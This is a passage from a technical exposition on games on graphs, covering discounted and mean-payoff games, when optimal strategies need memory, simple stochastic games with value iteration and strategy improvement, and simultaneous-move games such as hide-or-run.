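Computing credits works well when the weights are small. The last two bounds depend much less on the size of the weights, so they are better for small graphs with very large weights. Björklund and Vorobyov also prove a bound of O(n²mW) for their method, so it runs in polynomial time when the weights are small.

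Ohlmann also describes a new recursive algorithm that treats the two players alike, but does not prove that it is faster than the older ones. Mean-payoff games translate into stochastic games with perfect information, for which Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Solving discounted games

Discounting makes the proof that a value exists much shorter. According to Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that discounted games have a value, for a wider class that includes games with chance. His argument uses an update like the one in value iteration. Given a number u(q) for every position q, each move from p to q with weight w gets the score

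(1 − λ)w + λu(q)

and the new number at p is the highest score if Max moves there or the lowest if Min does.

Suppose two sets of numbers differ by at most d at every position. The score of each move then differs by at most λd, and so does the highest or lowest score at each position. One update therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most λ, so the update is a contraction.

Repeated updates therefore converge to a set of numbers u\* that the update leaves unchanged. There is only one such set, because the difference d between any two would satisfy d ≤ λd, which means d = 0.

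These numbers are the values of the game. If Max always chooses a move with the highest score, then u\*(p) ≤ (1 − λ)w + λu\*(q) for every move that either player makes. Applying this inequality k times along a play from p₀ to pₖ gives

u\*(p₀) ≤ (1 − λ)(w₀ + λw₁ + … + λᵏ⁻¹wₖ₋₁) + λᵏu\*(pₖ)

The last term tends to 0 as k grows, so Max's payoff is at least u\*(p₀). Similarly, Min can keep Max's payoff at or below u\*(p₀) by always choosing a move with the lowest score. Both strategies are positional, so this proof requires neither the finite game nor the deletion of cycles.

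For the example with λ = 0.9, suppose that Max moves and Min returns. The values must then satisfy

u(x) = 0.4 + 0.9u(y) and u(y) = −0.1 + 0.9u(x)

The solution is u(x) = 31/19, or about 1.63, and u(y) = 26/19, or about 1.37. Checking the other two moves confirms that the strategies are optimal. Staying at x gives about 1.57, which is worse for Max than 1.63, and staying at y gives about 1.43, which is worse for Min than 1.37.

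Value iteration becomes slow as λ approaches 1. If it starts from zeros, its error after k updates is at most λᵏW. In the example, this bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 57 updates for λ = 0.9, but only after about 6,000 for λ = 0.999.

### Discount factors close to 1

In the example, "move, return" is optimal for every discount factor. The values at x and y are (4 − λ)/(1 + λ) and (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ), and both approach the mean-payoff value of 1.5:

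| Discount factor | Value at x | Value at y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 1.51 | 1.49 |

In other games, the best move depends on the discount factor λ. Suppose Max can receive 5 at once and then 1 forever, or 0 at once and then 2 forever. The discounted payoffs are 5 − 4λ and 2λ, so the first option is better when λ < 5/6 and the second when λ > 5/6. The second option has the higher mean payoff.

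*Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* defines a strategy as Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors λ close enough to 1. Both players always have positional Blackwell optimal strategies. For any pair of positional strategies, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, and two different ratios can be equal for only finitely many values of λ. There are finitely many pairs of positional strategies, so above some discount factor the order of their payoffs no longer changes.

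Blackwell optimal positional strategies are also optimal for the mean payoff, because the discounted payoff of a play that ends in a repeated cycle tends to the average weight on the cycle as λ approaches 1. A strategy that is optimal for the mean payoff may not be Blackwell optimal, because the mean payoff ignores the beginning of a play. For example, if Max chooses between receiving 5 or 0 at once and then receives 2 forever, both choices have a mean payoff of 2, but only taking the 5 is Blackwell optimal.

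## Deciding whether a payoff needs memory

Parity, mean and discounted payoffs have optimal positional strategies, but the proofs all differ. *Games where you can play optimally without any memory* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2005) gives a general test that can often replace such a proof for a new payoff. If the payoff passes, both players have optimal positional strategies on every finite graph. If it fails, then on some finite graph at least one player has no positional strategy that is optimal from every position.

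The test applies to payoffs that depend only on the sequence of labels on the edges of a play. The labels can be numbers, priorities or colours.

### Monotone and selective payoffs

A payoff is monotone for Max if Max's choice between two futures never has to depend on the past. The highest running average isn't monotone. Suppose Max can continue either with 2 followed by zeros or with ones forever. After the history 0, 0, 0, 0, the first option gives a highest average of 2/5 and the second approaches 1. After 1, 1, 1, 1, the first option gives 6/5 and the second gives 1. If both histories lead to the same position, no positional strategy makes the right choice after both.

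A payoff is selective for Max if Max cannot gain by mixing ways of returning to the same position. Suppose Max wins only by using both of two loops at one position infinitely often, as in the earlier game where Max had to alternate between two neighbours. This payoff isn't selective, because using only one loop loses, but it is monotone, because no finite history affects it. One bit of memory is enough for Max to win, since Max can record which loop came last and take the other.

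To state the conditions exactly, let x and y be finite label sequences, and let M, N and K be sets of finite label sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. M\* contains all the sequences one can make by joining members of M. [M] contains the endless sequences whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some member of M. For two sets of endless sequences, A ≤ B means that for every sequence in A, there is one in B that Max likes at least as much. A < B means that B contains a sequence that Max likes better than everything in A. The payoff is

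- monotone if [xM] < [xN] for some x implies [yM] ≤ [yN] for every y;
- selective if [x(M ∪ N)\*K] ≤ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK] for every x.

On the left side of the second condition, Max may mix cycles from M and N in any order and may eventually leave for K. On the right side, Max must either use cycles from only one of M and N or leave for K at once.

Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both players have optimal positional strategies on all finite graphs exactly when the payoff is monotone and selective under both Max's order of preference and Min's, which is the reverse.

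### Why the conditions are enough

The proof is by induction on the number of edges beyond the one each position must have. If Max never has a choice, Max's only strategy is positional. Otherwise, let t be a position where Max has several moves, and divide these moves into two groups. Game 0 keeps only the first group at t, and game 1 keeps only the second. Both games have fewer edges, so by induction they have positional saddle points (σ₀, τ₀) and (σ₁, τ₁).

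Let K₀ be the set of label sequences that can follow t in game 0 when Min uses τ₀, and define K₁ likewise for game 1 and τ₁. Because the payoff is monotone, one of these sets is at least as good for Max as the other after every history. If it is K₀, then σ₀ is optimal in the full game.

To show this, we give Min a strategy that prevents Max from getting more than the value of game 0. Min uses τ₀ until the first visit to t. From then on, Min remembers which group Max's last move from t came from, and uses τ₀ if it was the first group and τ₁ if it was the second. A play that reaches t consists of a history, some cycles through t from either game, and possibly a last part that never returns to t. Because the payoff is selective, Max cannot gain by mixing cycles from the two games. The alternatives without mixing are no better than K₀, so Max gets no more than in game 0.

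Min's strategy here uses one bit of memory. Exchanging the players' roles gives another saddle point, in which Min's strategy is positional. Combining Max's strategy from the first saddle point with Min's from the second gives a positional saddle point.

### Checking graphs that one player controls

Checking the two conditions directly for all sets M, N and K is laborious, but it isn't necessary. If Max has optimal positional strategies on every finite graph where Max owns all the positions, and Min has them on every finite graph where Min does, then both players have them on every finite two-player graph.

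This follows from the other half of the theorem's proof. Suppose the payoff is not monotone for Max, so that Max prefers N to M after x and M to N after y. We can build a graph owned by Max in which x and y lead to the same position, where Max chooses between M and N. A positional strategy makes the same choice after x and y, so it is suboptimal after one of them. A similar graph, with cycles from M and N at one position, shows that the payoff must be selective.

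Mean payoff easily passes the test. If Max owns the whole graph, Max goes to the reachable simple cycle with the highest average and stays on it. No play does better, by the earlier argument of deleting cycles. Likewise, if Min owns the whole graph, Min goes to the reachable simple cycle with the lowest average and stays on it.

The check shows which strategies are enough, but it doesn't give the value. In the earlier two-position game with value 1.5, the cycles have averages 1, 1.5 and 2. Max would get 2 if Max owned both positions, and 1 if Min owned them.

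Gimbert and Zielonka used the same method on a new payoff in which each edge has a priority and a reward. The payoff is the average reward on the edges whose priority is the highest that occurs infinitely often. This gives mean payoff when there is a single priority, and a parity game when even priorities have reward 1 and odd ones have reward 0. A player who owns the whole graph again only has to find the best simple cycle, so both players have optimal positional strategies.

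For continuous payoffs, the check is even shorter. A payoff is continuous if any two plays that agree for long enough have nearly the same payoff. *Continuous Positional Payoffs* (2020) shows that such a payoff has optimal positional strategies if putting the same finite history in front of two plays never reverses the order of their payoffs. Discounted payoff meets this condition because a history of k moves multiplies both payoffs by λᵏ and adds the same amount to each.

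One has to check the graphs that each player controls alone. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2020) point out in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* that a player may need no memory on any of these graphs but still need it against an opponent.

### Payoffs that need a fixed amount of memory

Bouyer and colleagues extended the theorem to strategies with finite memory. They describe the memory as a finite machine, called a memory skeleton, that changes state as it reads the labels of a play. A player's next move may depend on the current position and the machine's state. The same skeleton must work on every graph.

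The payoff must still be monotone and selective, but monotone only for histories that bring the skeleton to the same state, and selective only for cycles that return the skeleton to its starting state. Both players have optimal strategies based on the skeleton on all finite graphs exactly when these conditions hold for both players.

For example, suppose Max must visit two targets at least once each. From the starting position, Max can visit target 1 and come back, or go to target 2 and stay there forever. Max has to visit target 1 first, and then choose differently on returning to the start. A skeleton with three states is enough on every graph:

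- Max has visited neither target.
- Max has visited only target 2.
- Max has visited target 1.

The last state doesn't record whether Max has also visited target 2, but if Max has, Max has already won and any move will do. No two-state skeleton is enough on every graph. For k targets, *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) gives upper bounds of 2^k − 1 memory states for Max and k-choose-⌊k/2⌋ for Min. With ten targets, these bounds are 1,023 and 252.

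The one-player check also works for strategies with memory. If one skeleton is enough for Max on graphs where only Max moves, and another is enough for Min on graphs where only Min moves, then running the two side by side is enough for both players on all graphs. If the two skeletons have three and four states, the combined one has at most twelve.

This check can fail if the memory may grow with the graph. In a counterexample by Bouyer and colleagues, edges carry whole numbers, and Max wins if their running total tends to infinity or equals zero infinitely often. On graphs where one player makes every move, that player can win with finite memory whenever winning is possible. But now take a graph where Max has a position with a loop worth −1, Min has one with a loop worth +1, and moves between the two are worth 0. Max can win by always bringing the total back to zero before moving to Min's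 position, since the total then tends to infinity if Min stays there forever and keeps returning to zero if Min keeps coming back.

Max cannot do this with a fixed number of memory states, m. Max either leaves the loop after fewer than m rounds or repeats a memory state and stays forever, which sends the total to minus infinity. Min can therefore win by raising the total to 2m before every return to Max's position. The total then stays between m and 2m while the players keep moving back and forth. On a graph that Max owns alone, Max faces only a limited number of totals, but here Min can create as many as needed.

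Combining several goals often increases the memory needed. Single energy and mean-payoff conditions are equivalent, but Bouyer and colleagues report that Max may need exponential memory to satisfy several energy conditions at once and infinite memory to satisfy several mean-payoff conditions.

### A payoff that needs unlimited memory

Suppose Max owns a position s with a loop worth 1. Max can also make a detour from s to a target and back, which takes two moves worth 0 each. Max gets the long-run average if the play visits the target infinitely often, and −1 otherwise.

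Max can get an average of 1 by visiting the target less and less often. In round j, Max takes the loop j times and then makes the detour. After k rounds, Max has received a total of k(k + 1)/2 in k(k + 1)/2 + 2k moves, which is an average of (k + 1)/(k + 5). This average is about 0.96 after 100 rounds and 0.996 after 1,000, and it tends to 1.

No finite-memory strategy gets an average of 1, so Max needs an unbounded counter to reach it. With m memory states, the play eventually repeats a cycle that passes through s at most m times. At least one of these visits must lead to the target, so the cycle contains at most m − 1 loops and at least two moves worth 0. The average is therefore at most (m − 1)/(m + 1). Max can reach this bound by counting to m, so 199 states are enough for an average of 0.99.

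The payoff fails the test because it isn't selective. Always taking the loop gives −1 and always making the detour gives 0, but combining the two gives a higher payoff.

*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) shows that in games that combine an average with a parity condition, as this one does, Max has an optimal positional strategy whenever Max has an optimal strategy with finite memory. This is because if repeating a better cycle several times between visits to the target helps, repeating it for longer and longer helps even more. Min never needs memory in these games, according to *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011).

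### Memory and randomisation

Max's strategy of visiting the target ever more rarely is pure, because the history determines every move. A player can therefore need memory without needing to randomise. However, randomisation can sometimes replace memory. If Max uses a memoryless strategy that makes the detour with probability p at every visit to s, the play visits the target infinitely often with probability 1, and the average is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is about 0.99 for p = 1/200.

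*Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) proves a general version for games that combine mean payoff with a Büchi condition. Max can get as close to the value as desired with certainty by using a pure strategy with finite memory, or with probability 1 by using a randomised strategy without memory. The randomised strategy isn't certain to work because the coin flips could in principle keep Max at s forever.

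Random choice can't always replace memory. Suppose a position has two loops, a and b, and Max must eventually alternate between them forever to win. One bit of memory is enough to do this. If Max instead chooses by tossing a coin, biased or not, repeats keep occurring with probability 1 and Max loses.

### When only one player must do without memory

A programmer who uses a game to design a program only has to build Max's strategy, so it doesn't matter whether Min needs memory. *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (Ohlmann, 2022) gives a test for whether Max needs memory. The test uses what Ohlmann calls monotone graphs and works for games on both finite and infinite graphs.

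The positions of a monotone graph are ranked from low to high. Whenever the graph has an edge from v to v′, it also has an edge with the same label from every position ranked at or above v to every position ranked at or below v′. For an energy game, the positions can be the possible credits 0, 1, 2, … and ∞. An edge with weight w leads from credit c to credit c′ whenever c + w ≥ c′. Raising c or lowering c′ never breaks this inequality, so the graph is monotone.

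With this ranking, we can turn an optimal strategy with memory into a positional one. We rank each combination of position and memory state by the credit Max needs from there. At each position, Max always makes the move that the strategy prescribes in the memory state with the lowest rank. If that move has weight w and the lowest ranks at the positions before and after it are c and c′, then c + w ≥ c′, so a Max who starts with credit c has enough left to continue from the next position.

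The general theorem also requires that every non-empty set of positions has a lowest-ranked member and that the ranked graph is universal. Universal means that one can map any graph up to a given size into it, keeping all labelled edges and without making the value of any position worse. Ohlmann proved that if such ranked graphs exist for every size, the player has optimal positional strategies on all graphs. The converse holds if the payoff has a neutral label, roughly one that can occur anywhere in a play without changing the payoff. Ohlmann conjectured that the converse holds even without one.

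*Characterising memory in infinite games* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2022) extended the theorem to strategies with memory. Its graphs may contain positions that the ranking doesn't compare, and the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable positions corresponds to the number of memory states a player needs.

Eryk Kopczyński conjectured that if Max can win without memory under each of two conditions, Max can also do so when satisfying either one is enough, provided that finite histories don't affect whether the conditions are met. Ohlmann reports that Alexander Kozachinskiy disproved this for finite graphs. Ohlmann proved that Max still needs no memory when the conditions are ranked by importance, so that the labels of the most important condition decide the winner if they occur infinitely often and the next condition decides otherwise. *Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives*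 (2025) studies combinations of infinitely many conditions.

### Labels on positions instead of edges

Whether a payoff needs memory can also depend on whether the labels are on edges or positions. A label on a position is equivalent to the same label on every edge that leaves it, so a payoff that needs no memory with labels on edges needs none with labels on positions. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026) shows that the converse is false, using the condition that labels a and b must eventually alternate. If a and b label two loops at one position, Max needs one bit of memory to remember which loop was taken last. If they label two positions, Max can alternate without memory by always moving from a to b and from b to a.

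For win-or-lose conditions with finitely many labels on positions, where finite histories don't affect the winner, both players can do without memory on all finite and infinite graphs exactly when the condition is a parity condition on pairs of consecutive labels. For example, alternation between labels a and b can be expressed by giving the pairs ab and ba priority 0 and the pairs aa and bb priority 1. To test whether a condition needs memory, it is enough to check graphs with a single player and at most one position where that player has a choice.

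Thomas Colcombet and Damian Niwiński showed in 2006 that, when labels are on edges, only parity conditions on single labels have this property. Their theorem requires the strategies to work on infinite graphs too, so it doesn't rule out mean payoff on finite graphs. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) notes that mean payoff can require infinite memory on infinite graphs.

Berthon and Le Roux also cite a 2026 paper by Colcombet and Olivier Idir on finite graphs with labels on edges. It characterises which of the conditions that a finite automaton can check never require memory for one given player. For general payoffs with labels on positions, Berthon and Le Roux leave open whether checking one-player graphs is still enough.

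## Adding chance moves

Chance in the rules of a game doesn't force players to randomise their own choices. In backgammon, the players roll dice before they move, so the winner is uncertain even if both follow fixed plans. In matching pennies, the only chance comes from the players, who may toss their coins instead of choosing a side. If players take turns and see every result, both have optimal pure strategies for the payoffs in this section, even when the rules include chance, and these strategies are positional.

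A game graph with chance has a third kind of position, which belongs to neither player. From a chance position, the token moves along a random edge, with probabilities fixed by the rules. Two pure strategies no longer determine a single play, so f(σ, τ) now means the expected payoff. The definitions of maximin, minimax and saddle point stay the same.

### Simple stochastic games

Anne Condon studied a basic version, the simple stochastic game, in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). Some positions belong to Max, some to Min, and the rest are "average" positions, from which the token moves to each neighbour with equal probability. The two terminal positions are the 1-sink and the 0-sink. Max wins if the token reaches the 1-sink and loses otherwise, including when play never ends. The value is therefore the highest probability of reaching the 1-sink that Max can guarantee.

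Coin tosses can produce other probabilities. To choose among three moves with probability 1/3 each, one can toss a coin twice, assign three of the four results to the moves, and start again after the fourth. A terminal position with payoff 0.4 is equivalent to a chance move that leads to the 1-sink with probability 0.4 and to the 0-sink otherwise. The examples below use such payoffs and probabilities directly.

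### Putting the threshold on the expected payoff

Suppose Max chooses between a sure payoff of 0.4 and a fair coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In the threshold game at 0.4, Max always wins with the sure payoff but wins only half the time with the coin. The coin is still the better choice in the original game because its expected payoff is 0.5.

Combining the answers for different thresholds doesn't help. With payoffs of 0, 0.4 and 1, the expected payoff is

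0.4 × (probability of at least 0.4) + 0.6 × (probability of 1)

The sure option makes the first probability 1, and the coin makes the second 1/2. Together these would give 0.7, but Max cannot choose both options at once.

With chance moves, the question should be whether Max can guarantee an expected payoff of at least t. We can't classify individual plays as wins or losses for this question, because a payoff of 0 may result from a good strategy and bad luck. Neither Martin's theorem nor the attractor algorithm therefore applies to it. The threshold theorem still holds for a finite table of expected payoffs, but we need another method to determine who wins at each threshold.

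Attractors can still identify positions where the outcome is certain or impossible:

- To find where Max can reach the target with positive probability, treat chance positions as Max's.
- To find where Max can reach it on every possible play, treat them as Min's.

Between these two cases, Max may reach the target with probability 1 but not on every play. *Simple Stochastic Games* (Zielonka, 2018) gives the example of a position from which the token moves to the target or stays put, each with probability 1/2. The token can stay there forever, but the probability of this is 0. The algorithm for Büchi games finds all the positions from which Max can reach the target with probability 1 if it treats chance positions as Max's when computing Max's attractor and as Min's when computing Min's.

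### Solving a small game

| Position | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | Max | end with 0.4, or go to c |
| **b** | Min | end with 0.44, or go to a |
| **c** | chance | end with 1, end with 0, or go to b, with probability 1/3 each |

The optimality equations are the rules of backward induction, with an average at each chance position:

v(a) = max(0.4, v(c))

v(b) = min(0.44, v(a))

v(c) = (1 + 0 + v(b))/3

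We can solve them by guessing the players' choices, computing the numbers and checking the guess. Suppose Max goes to c and Min returns to a. All three positions then have the same number v, with v = (1 + v)/3, so v = 0.5. But Min would rather end the game with 0.44, so this guess is wrong.

If Min ends the game instead, v(b) = 0.44 and v(c) = 1.44/3 = 0.48, so v(a) = 0.48. Max prefers 0.48 to 0.4 and Min prefers 0.44 to 0.48, so neither wants to change. The value at a is 0.48.

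### Why pure positional strategies are enough

First suppose that the game also stops with a small probability ε at every move, with payoff 0. This has the same effect as discounting with λ = 1 − ε, because a later payoff counts only if the game lasts that long. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, as in discounted games. The proof still holds with chance positions, because averaging two sets of numbers with the same weights gives results that differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding numbers.

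As in discounted games, Max plays optimally by always moving to a position with the highest number, and Min by always moving to one with the lowest. Both strategies are positional. The proof of optimality is the same, except that it tracks the expected number from move to move.

As ε shrinks through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, some pair of positional strategies (σ\*, τ\*) is a saddle point for infinitely many of these values, because there are only finitely many such pairs. For any two fixed strategies, the expected payoff tends to its value in the original game, because a play that reaches a terminal position does so after finitely many moves, and the probability of stopping before then tends to 0. The inequalities that define a saddle point still hold in the limit, so (σ\*, τ\*) is a saddle point of the original game.

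The result came from games with a long-run average payoff. Dean Gillette published a proof for these games in 1957, but it contained an error, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman repaired in *Stochastic Games with Perfect Information and Time Average Payoff* (1969). By their theorem, both players have optimal pure positional strategies if moves are visible, with or without chance moves. Andersson notes that the theorem also covers terminal payoffs. One replaces each terminal position with a loop that pays that position's payoff at every move, and lets all other moves pay 0.

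Discounted games and parity games with chance moves also have optimal positional strategies. All four types of game can be translated into one another in polynomial time, so the polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai lists solves all of them.

### When a cycle gives several solutions

Without the extra stopping probability, the equations can have more than one solution. Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, give an example with two positions, p and q. Min owns p, but its only move leads to q. At q, Max can go to p or take a chance move that wins, loses or stays at q, with probability 1/3 each. The equations are

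v(p) = v(q)

v(q) = max(v(p), (1 + v(q))/3)

If Max keeps taking the chance move, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the value is 1/2. But the equations also hold if we assign both positions 0.9, or any other number from 1/2 to 1. Going to p then seems to be worth that number, although Max never wins by always going there.

The value is always the least solution. To prove this, we assign 1 to the 1-sink and 0 to every other position, then update the numbers repeatedly. After k updates, each number is the highest probability with which Max can guarantee reaching the 1-sink within k moves. The numbers never fall. They also never exceed those of any solution, because they start no higher and updating larger numbers never gives smaller results. Their limit is therefore the least solution. Max can guarantee a probability as close to this limit as desired by planning for enough moves. If Min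 always moves to a position where the limit is lowest, the expected limit at the current position never rises, so Max cannot do better.

Another remedy is to turn the game into a stopping game, in which play reaches a sink with probability 1 whatever the players do. The equations of a stopping game have only one solution. To convert any game, one adds a small probability ε of moving to the 0-sink at every move. With ε = 0.01, the number at q becomes 0.99/2.01, or about 0.493. If ε is small enough, rounding recovers the original value, because that value is a fraction whose denominator is at most 4ⁿ, where n is the number of positions. But ε must be smaller than 1/4ⁿ. Křetínský and colleagues point out that with only 27 positions, this bound is below 10^−16, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The conversion is therefore useful in proofs but rarely in practice.

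### Strategy improvement

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published a method in 1966 that improves one player's strategy step by step:

1. Choose a positional strategy for Max.
2. Find Min's best reply and compute the resulting number at every position.
3. Wherever another move would take Max to a strictly higher number, switch to the best such move.
4. If anything changed, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

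In the game with positions a, b and c, suppose Max starts by taking the 0.4:

| Round | Max at a | Min's reply at b | v(a) | v(b) | v(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | end with 0.4 | go to a | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.467 |
| 2 | go to c | end with 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

After the first round, the number at c is above 0.4, so Max switches, which changes Min's best reply. After the second round, neither player can improve, so both strategies are optimal.

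In step 2, Max's moves are fixed, so only Min has choices to make, and linear programming can solve the problem. Zielonka proves that each switch lowers no position's number and raises at least one. No strategy can therefore occur twice, and Max has finitely many positional strategies, so the method must finish.

Max must switch moves only when the new move is strictly better. In the game with p and q, suppose Max already takes the chance move at q, which gives both positions the value 1/2. Moving from q to p looks equally good, but switching to that move would make play cycle forever and reduce Max's chance of winning to 0.

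Křetínský and colleagues also require the first strategy to end the game with probability 1, which Zielonka's proof does not require. Any first strategy works if step 2 gives endless play its true payoff of 0, but a program that solves the equations in step 2 may find one of the false solutions.

### Why a small change is not a safe stopping rule

In these games, value iteration starts with 1 at the 1-sink and 0 elsewhere. Each update takes little computation. The widely used model checker PRISM, which analyses systems with chance, uses this method by default. But the numbers may never reach the values exactly, so the program needs a stopping rule.

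A common rule is to stop once no number changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.001. Suppose a position has a single chance move, which wins with probability 0.01, loses with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays put. Its value is 1/2. After k updates its number is 0.5(1 − 0.98ᵏ), so the program stops after 115 updates with an answer of 0.451.

The error can be much worse. If winning and losing each have probability 0.0005, the value is still 1/2, but the first update raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0005, so the program stops at once and returns that. If Max could take a sure payoff of 0.4 instead, the program would recommend it, although the chance move is better.

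The size of the last change in the computed values does not by itself show how far they are from their limits. In discounted games, the discount factor bounds the remaining distance. For games with chance moves and no discounting, Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) report in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that the only available guarantee required an exponential number of updates, which was impractical even for small games.

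### Closing in from both sides

Kelmendi and colleagues gave the first practical stopping rule with a guarantee. Their program also computes upper bounds, which start at 1 everywhere except at positions from which no play can reach the 1-sink. It stops when the upper and lower bounds are close enough. The value lies between them, so the gap limits the error even if the program stops early.

But upper bounds can get stuck in a cycle. In the game with p and q, both upper bounds start at 1. The chance move at q would lower q's bound to 2/3, but moving to p still appears to be worth 1, so neither bound ever changes. The remedy, which Kelmendi and colleagues call deflating, is to lower both bounds to the bound for Max's best exit from the cycle, which here is the chance move.

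| Updates | Lower bound at q | Upper bound, plain | Upper bound, with deflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.49999 | 1 | 0.50001 |

If only Max moves in a cycle, one can merge its positions before starting, because they all have the value of the best exit. This fails if Min also has choices there. Suppose Min moves from a position m to r or s, and Max can return to m from either one, or exit with 0.3 from r and with 0.6 from s. Min always chooses r, so m and r have value 0.3, while s has value 0.6 because Max can exit from it immediately. Merging all three would incorrectly give s the same value as m and r.

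Kelmendi and colleagues therefore use the current lower bounds to guess which positions share an exit. In this game, the program finds that r is worse for Max than s, so it deflates m and r to 0.3 and leaves s unchanged. A wrong guess never pushes an upper bound below the true value, and as the lower bounds improve, the guesses become good enough for both bounds to converge.

Convergence can still be slow if chance keeps returning the token to the same place. In the earlier example where the token stays put with probability 0.98, the bounds need about 680 updates to come within one millionth of each other. Sound value iteration needs only one. After the first update, the probability of having won is 0.01 and the probability that the game is still undecided is 0.98. An undecided game is back where it began, so the probability of winning is

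0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.98² × 0.01 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5

In a larger graph, the token may be at a different undecided position after k moves. The method computes the ratio of "won" to "no longer undecided" for each such position, and uses the lowest and highest ratios to bound the chance of winning from there. In *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025) extended this method from one player to two and to graphs with cycles that the players can stay in forever. They present it as a basis for faster programs, not as a replacement for the existing ones.

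The value is harder to bound in parity games with chance. It is the least solution of the equations when Max has to reach a target, because endless play then loses, and the greatest solution when Max only has to avoid a forbidden set, because endless play then wins. In a parity game, Max wins by staying in some cycles and loses by staying in others, so the value may be neither. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026) gave the first value iteration with upper and lower bounds for these games in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*. At each stage, their algorithm finds the positions where one player wins with probability 1 in a smaller game that depends on the current bounds. It then adjusts the bounds so that neither player appears to gain by staying where the opponent would win. They proved that both bounds converge to the value. Earlier algorithms relied on strategy improvement, which solves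 a one-player game in every round.

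## Handling simultaneous moves, where pure strategies fail

In a simultaneous-move game on a graph, every position has its own table. Max picks a row while Min picks a column, and the chosen cell gives the next position. Both players see the result before they choose again. Turn-based games are the special case in which every table has only one row or only one column. A single table like matching pennies can make the pure maximin lower than the pure minimax. The players may then have to randomise, and the value becomes much harder to compute.

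### Matching pennies at one position

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a snowball fight in which Max throws at the left or right window of a house while Min stands behind one of them. Max wins by hitting Min.

If Max has one snowball, the game is matching pennies with payoffs 1 and 0, so its value is 1/2 and each player can guarantee that value by tossing a coin.

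Now suppose Max can keep throwing after a miss and loses only if no throw ever hits. A pure strategy still can't guarantee a hit, because it determines every throw from the history, and Min can always stand at the other window. But if Max tosses a coin to choose a window in each round, the probability of missing k times in a row is 1/2^k, so Max eventually hits with probability 1.

| Version | Pure maximin | Value | Pure minimax |
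|---|---|---|---|
| One throw | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Unlimited throws | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Hide or run

In a second game by de Alfaro and colleagues, Max hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while Min has a single snowball.

| | Min waits | Min throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Max hides** | they play another round | Max gets home |
| **Max runs** | Max gets home | Max is hit and loses |

Max also loses by hiding forever, so no pure strategy guarantees Max a win. If Max's strategy is to run in round 7 after six rounds without a throw, Min can win by waiting six times and then throwing. If Max's strategy is never to run, Min can win by never throwing.

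Suppose instead that Max runs with probability e in every round. If Min throws in some round, Max loses only by running in that same round, which happens with probability at most e. If Min never throws, Max eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. Max therefore wins with probability at least 1 − e. With e = 0.01, Max wins at least 99% of the time, but needs 100 rounds on average if Min keeps waiting.

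The value is therefore 1, but no strategy for Max attains it. If Max's strategy runs with probability 0 in every round while Min keeps waiting, Min wins by waiting forever. Otherwise, Min can wait until the first round in which Max might run, throw in that round, and win with positive probability.

Min even has a single strategy that keeps Max's probability of winning below 1, whatever strategy Max uses. Min throws with probability 1/4 in the first round and halves the probability each round after that. If the probability stayed the same, Max could hide until the snowball was gone. With shrinking probabilities, running is always risky, and so is hiding forever, because there is a positive probability that Min never throws. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that Min can't do this with finite memory, since the probabilities have to keep shrinking.

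A player can win in three senses: on every possible play, with probability 1, or with probability as close to 1 as desired. When moves are visible and there is no chance, all three are equivalent. When moves are visible but there is chance, only the last two are equivalent. Those two differ in hide-or-run, where moves are simultaneous and Max can win only in the third sense.

### Solving a table at every position

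The equations for these games have the same form as those for backward induction, with a matrix game in place of a maximum or minimum. The number v(p) must equal the value of the matrix game formed by replacing each next position q in the table at p with v(q).

Shapley's 1953 proof for discounted games covers these equations. If every entry of a table changes by at most d, the table's value also changes by at most d, so the update is still a contraction and the equations have exactly one solution. Both players have optimal randomised strategies that depend only on the current position.

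Hugh Everett studied games without discounting in 1957. When Max has to reach a target, the value is the least solution of the equations, as in simple stochastic games. Both players can get as close to the value as they like with randomised strategies that need no memory. Min also has an optimal strategy of this kind, but Max may have none.

In hide-or-run, let v be the value at the start. The table has rows (v, 1) and (1, 0). If Max hides with probability x, the expected payoff is xv + 1 − x when Min waits and x when Min throws. The two are equal when x = 1/(2 − v), which is also the value of the table. The equation is therefore

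v = 1/(2 − v), or (v − 1)² = 0

and the only solution is v = 1. Starting from 0, repeated updates give 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After k updates the number is k/(k + 1), which is the probability of winning within k rounds that Max can guarantee. With k rounds left, Max should run with probability 1/(k + 1).

With v = 1, the rows become (1, 1) and (1, 0), so hiding is always the best choice. But if Max always hides and Min keeps waiting, Max never gets home. The correct values therefore don't provide a good strategy here, even though the equation has only one solution.

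### Irrational values

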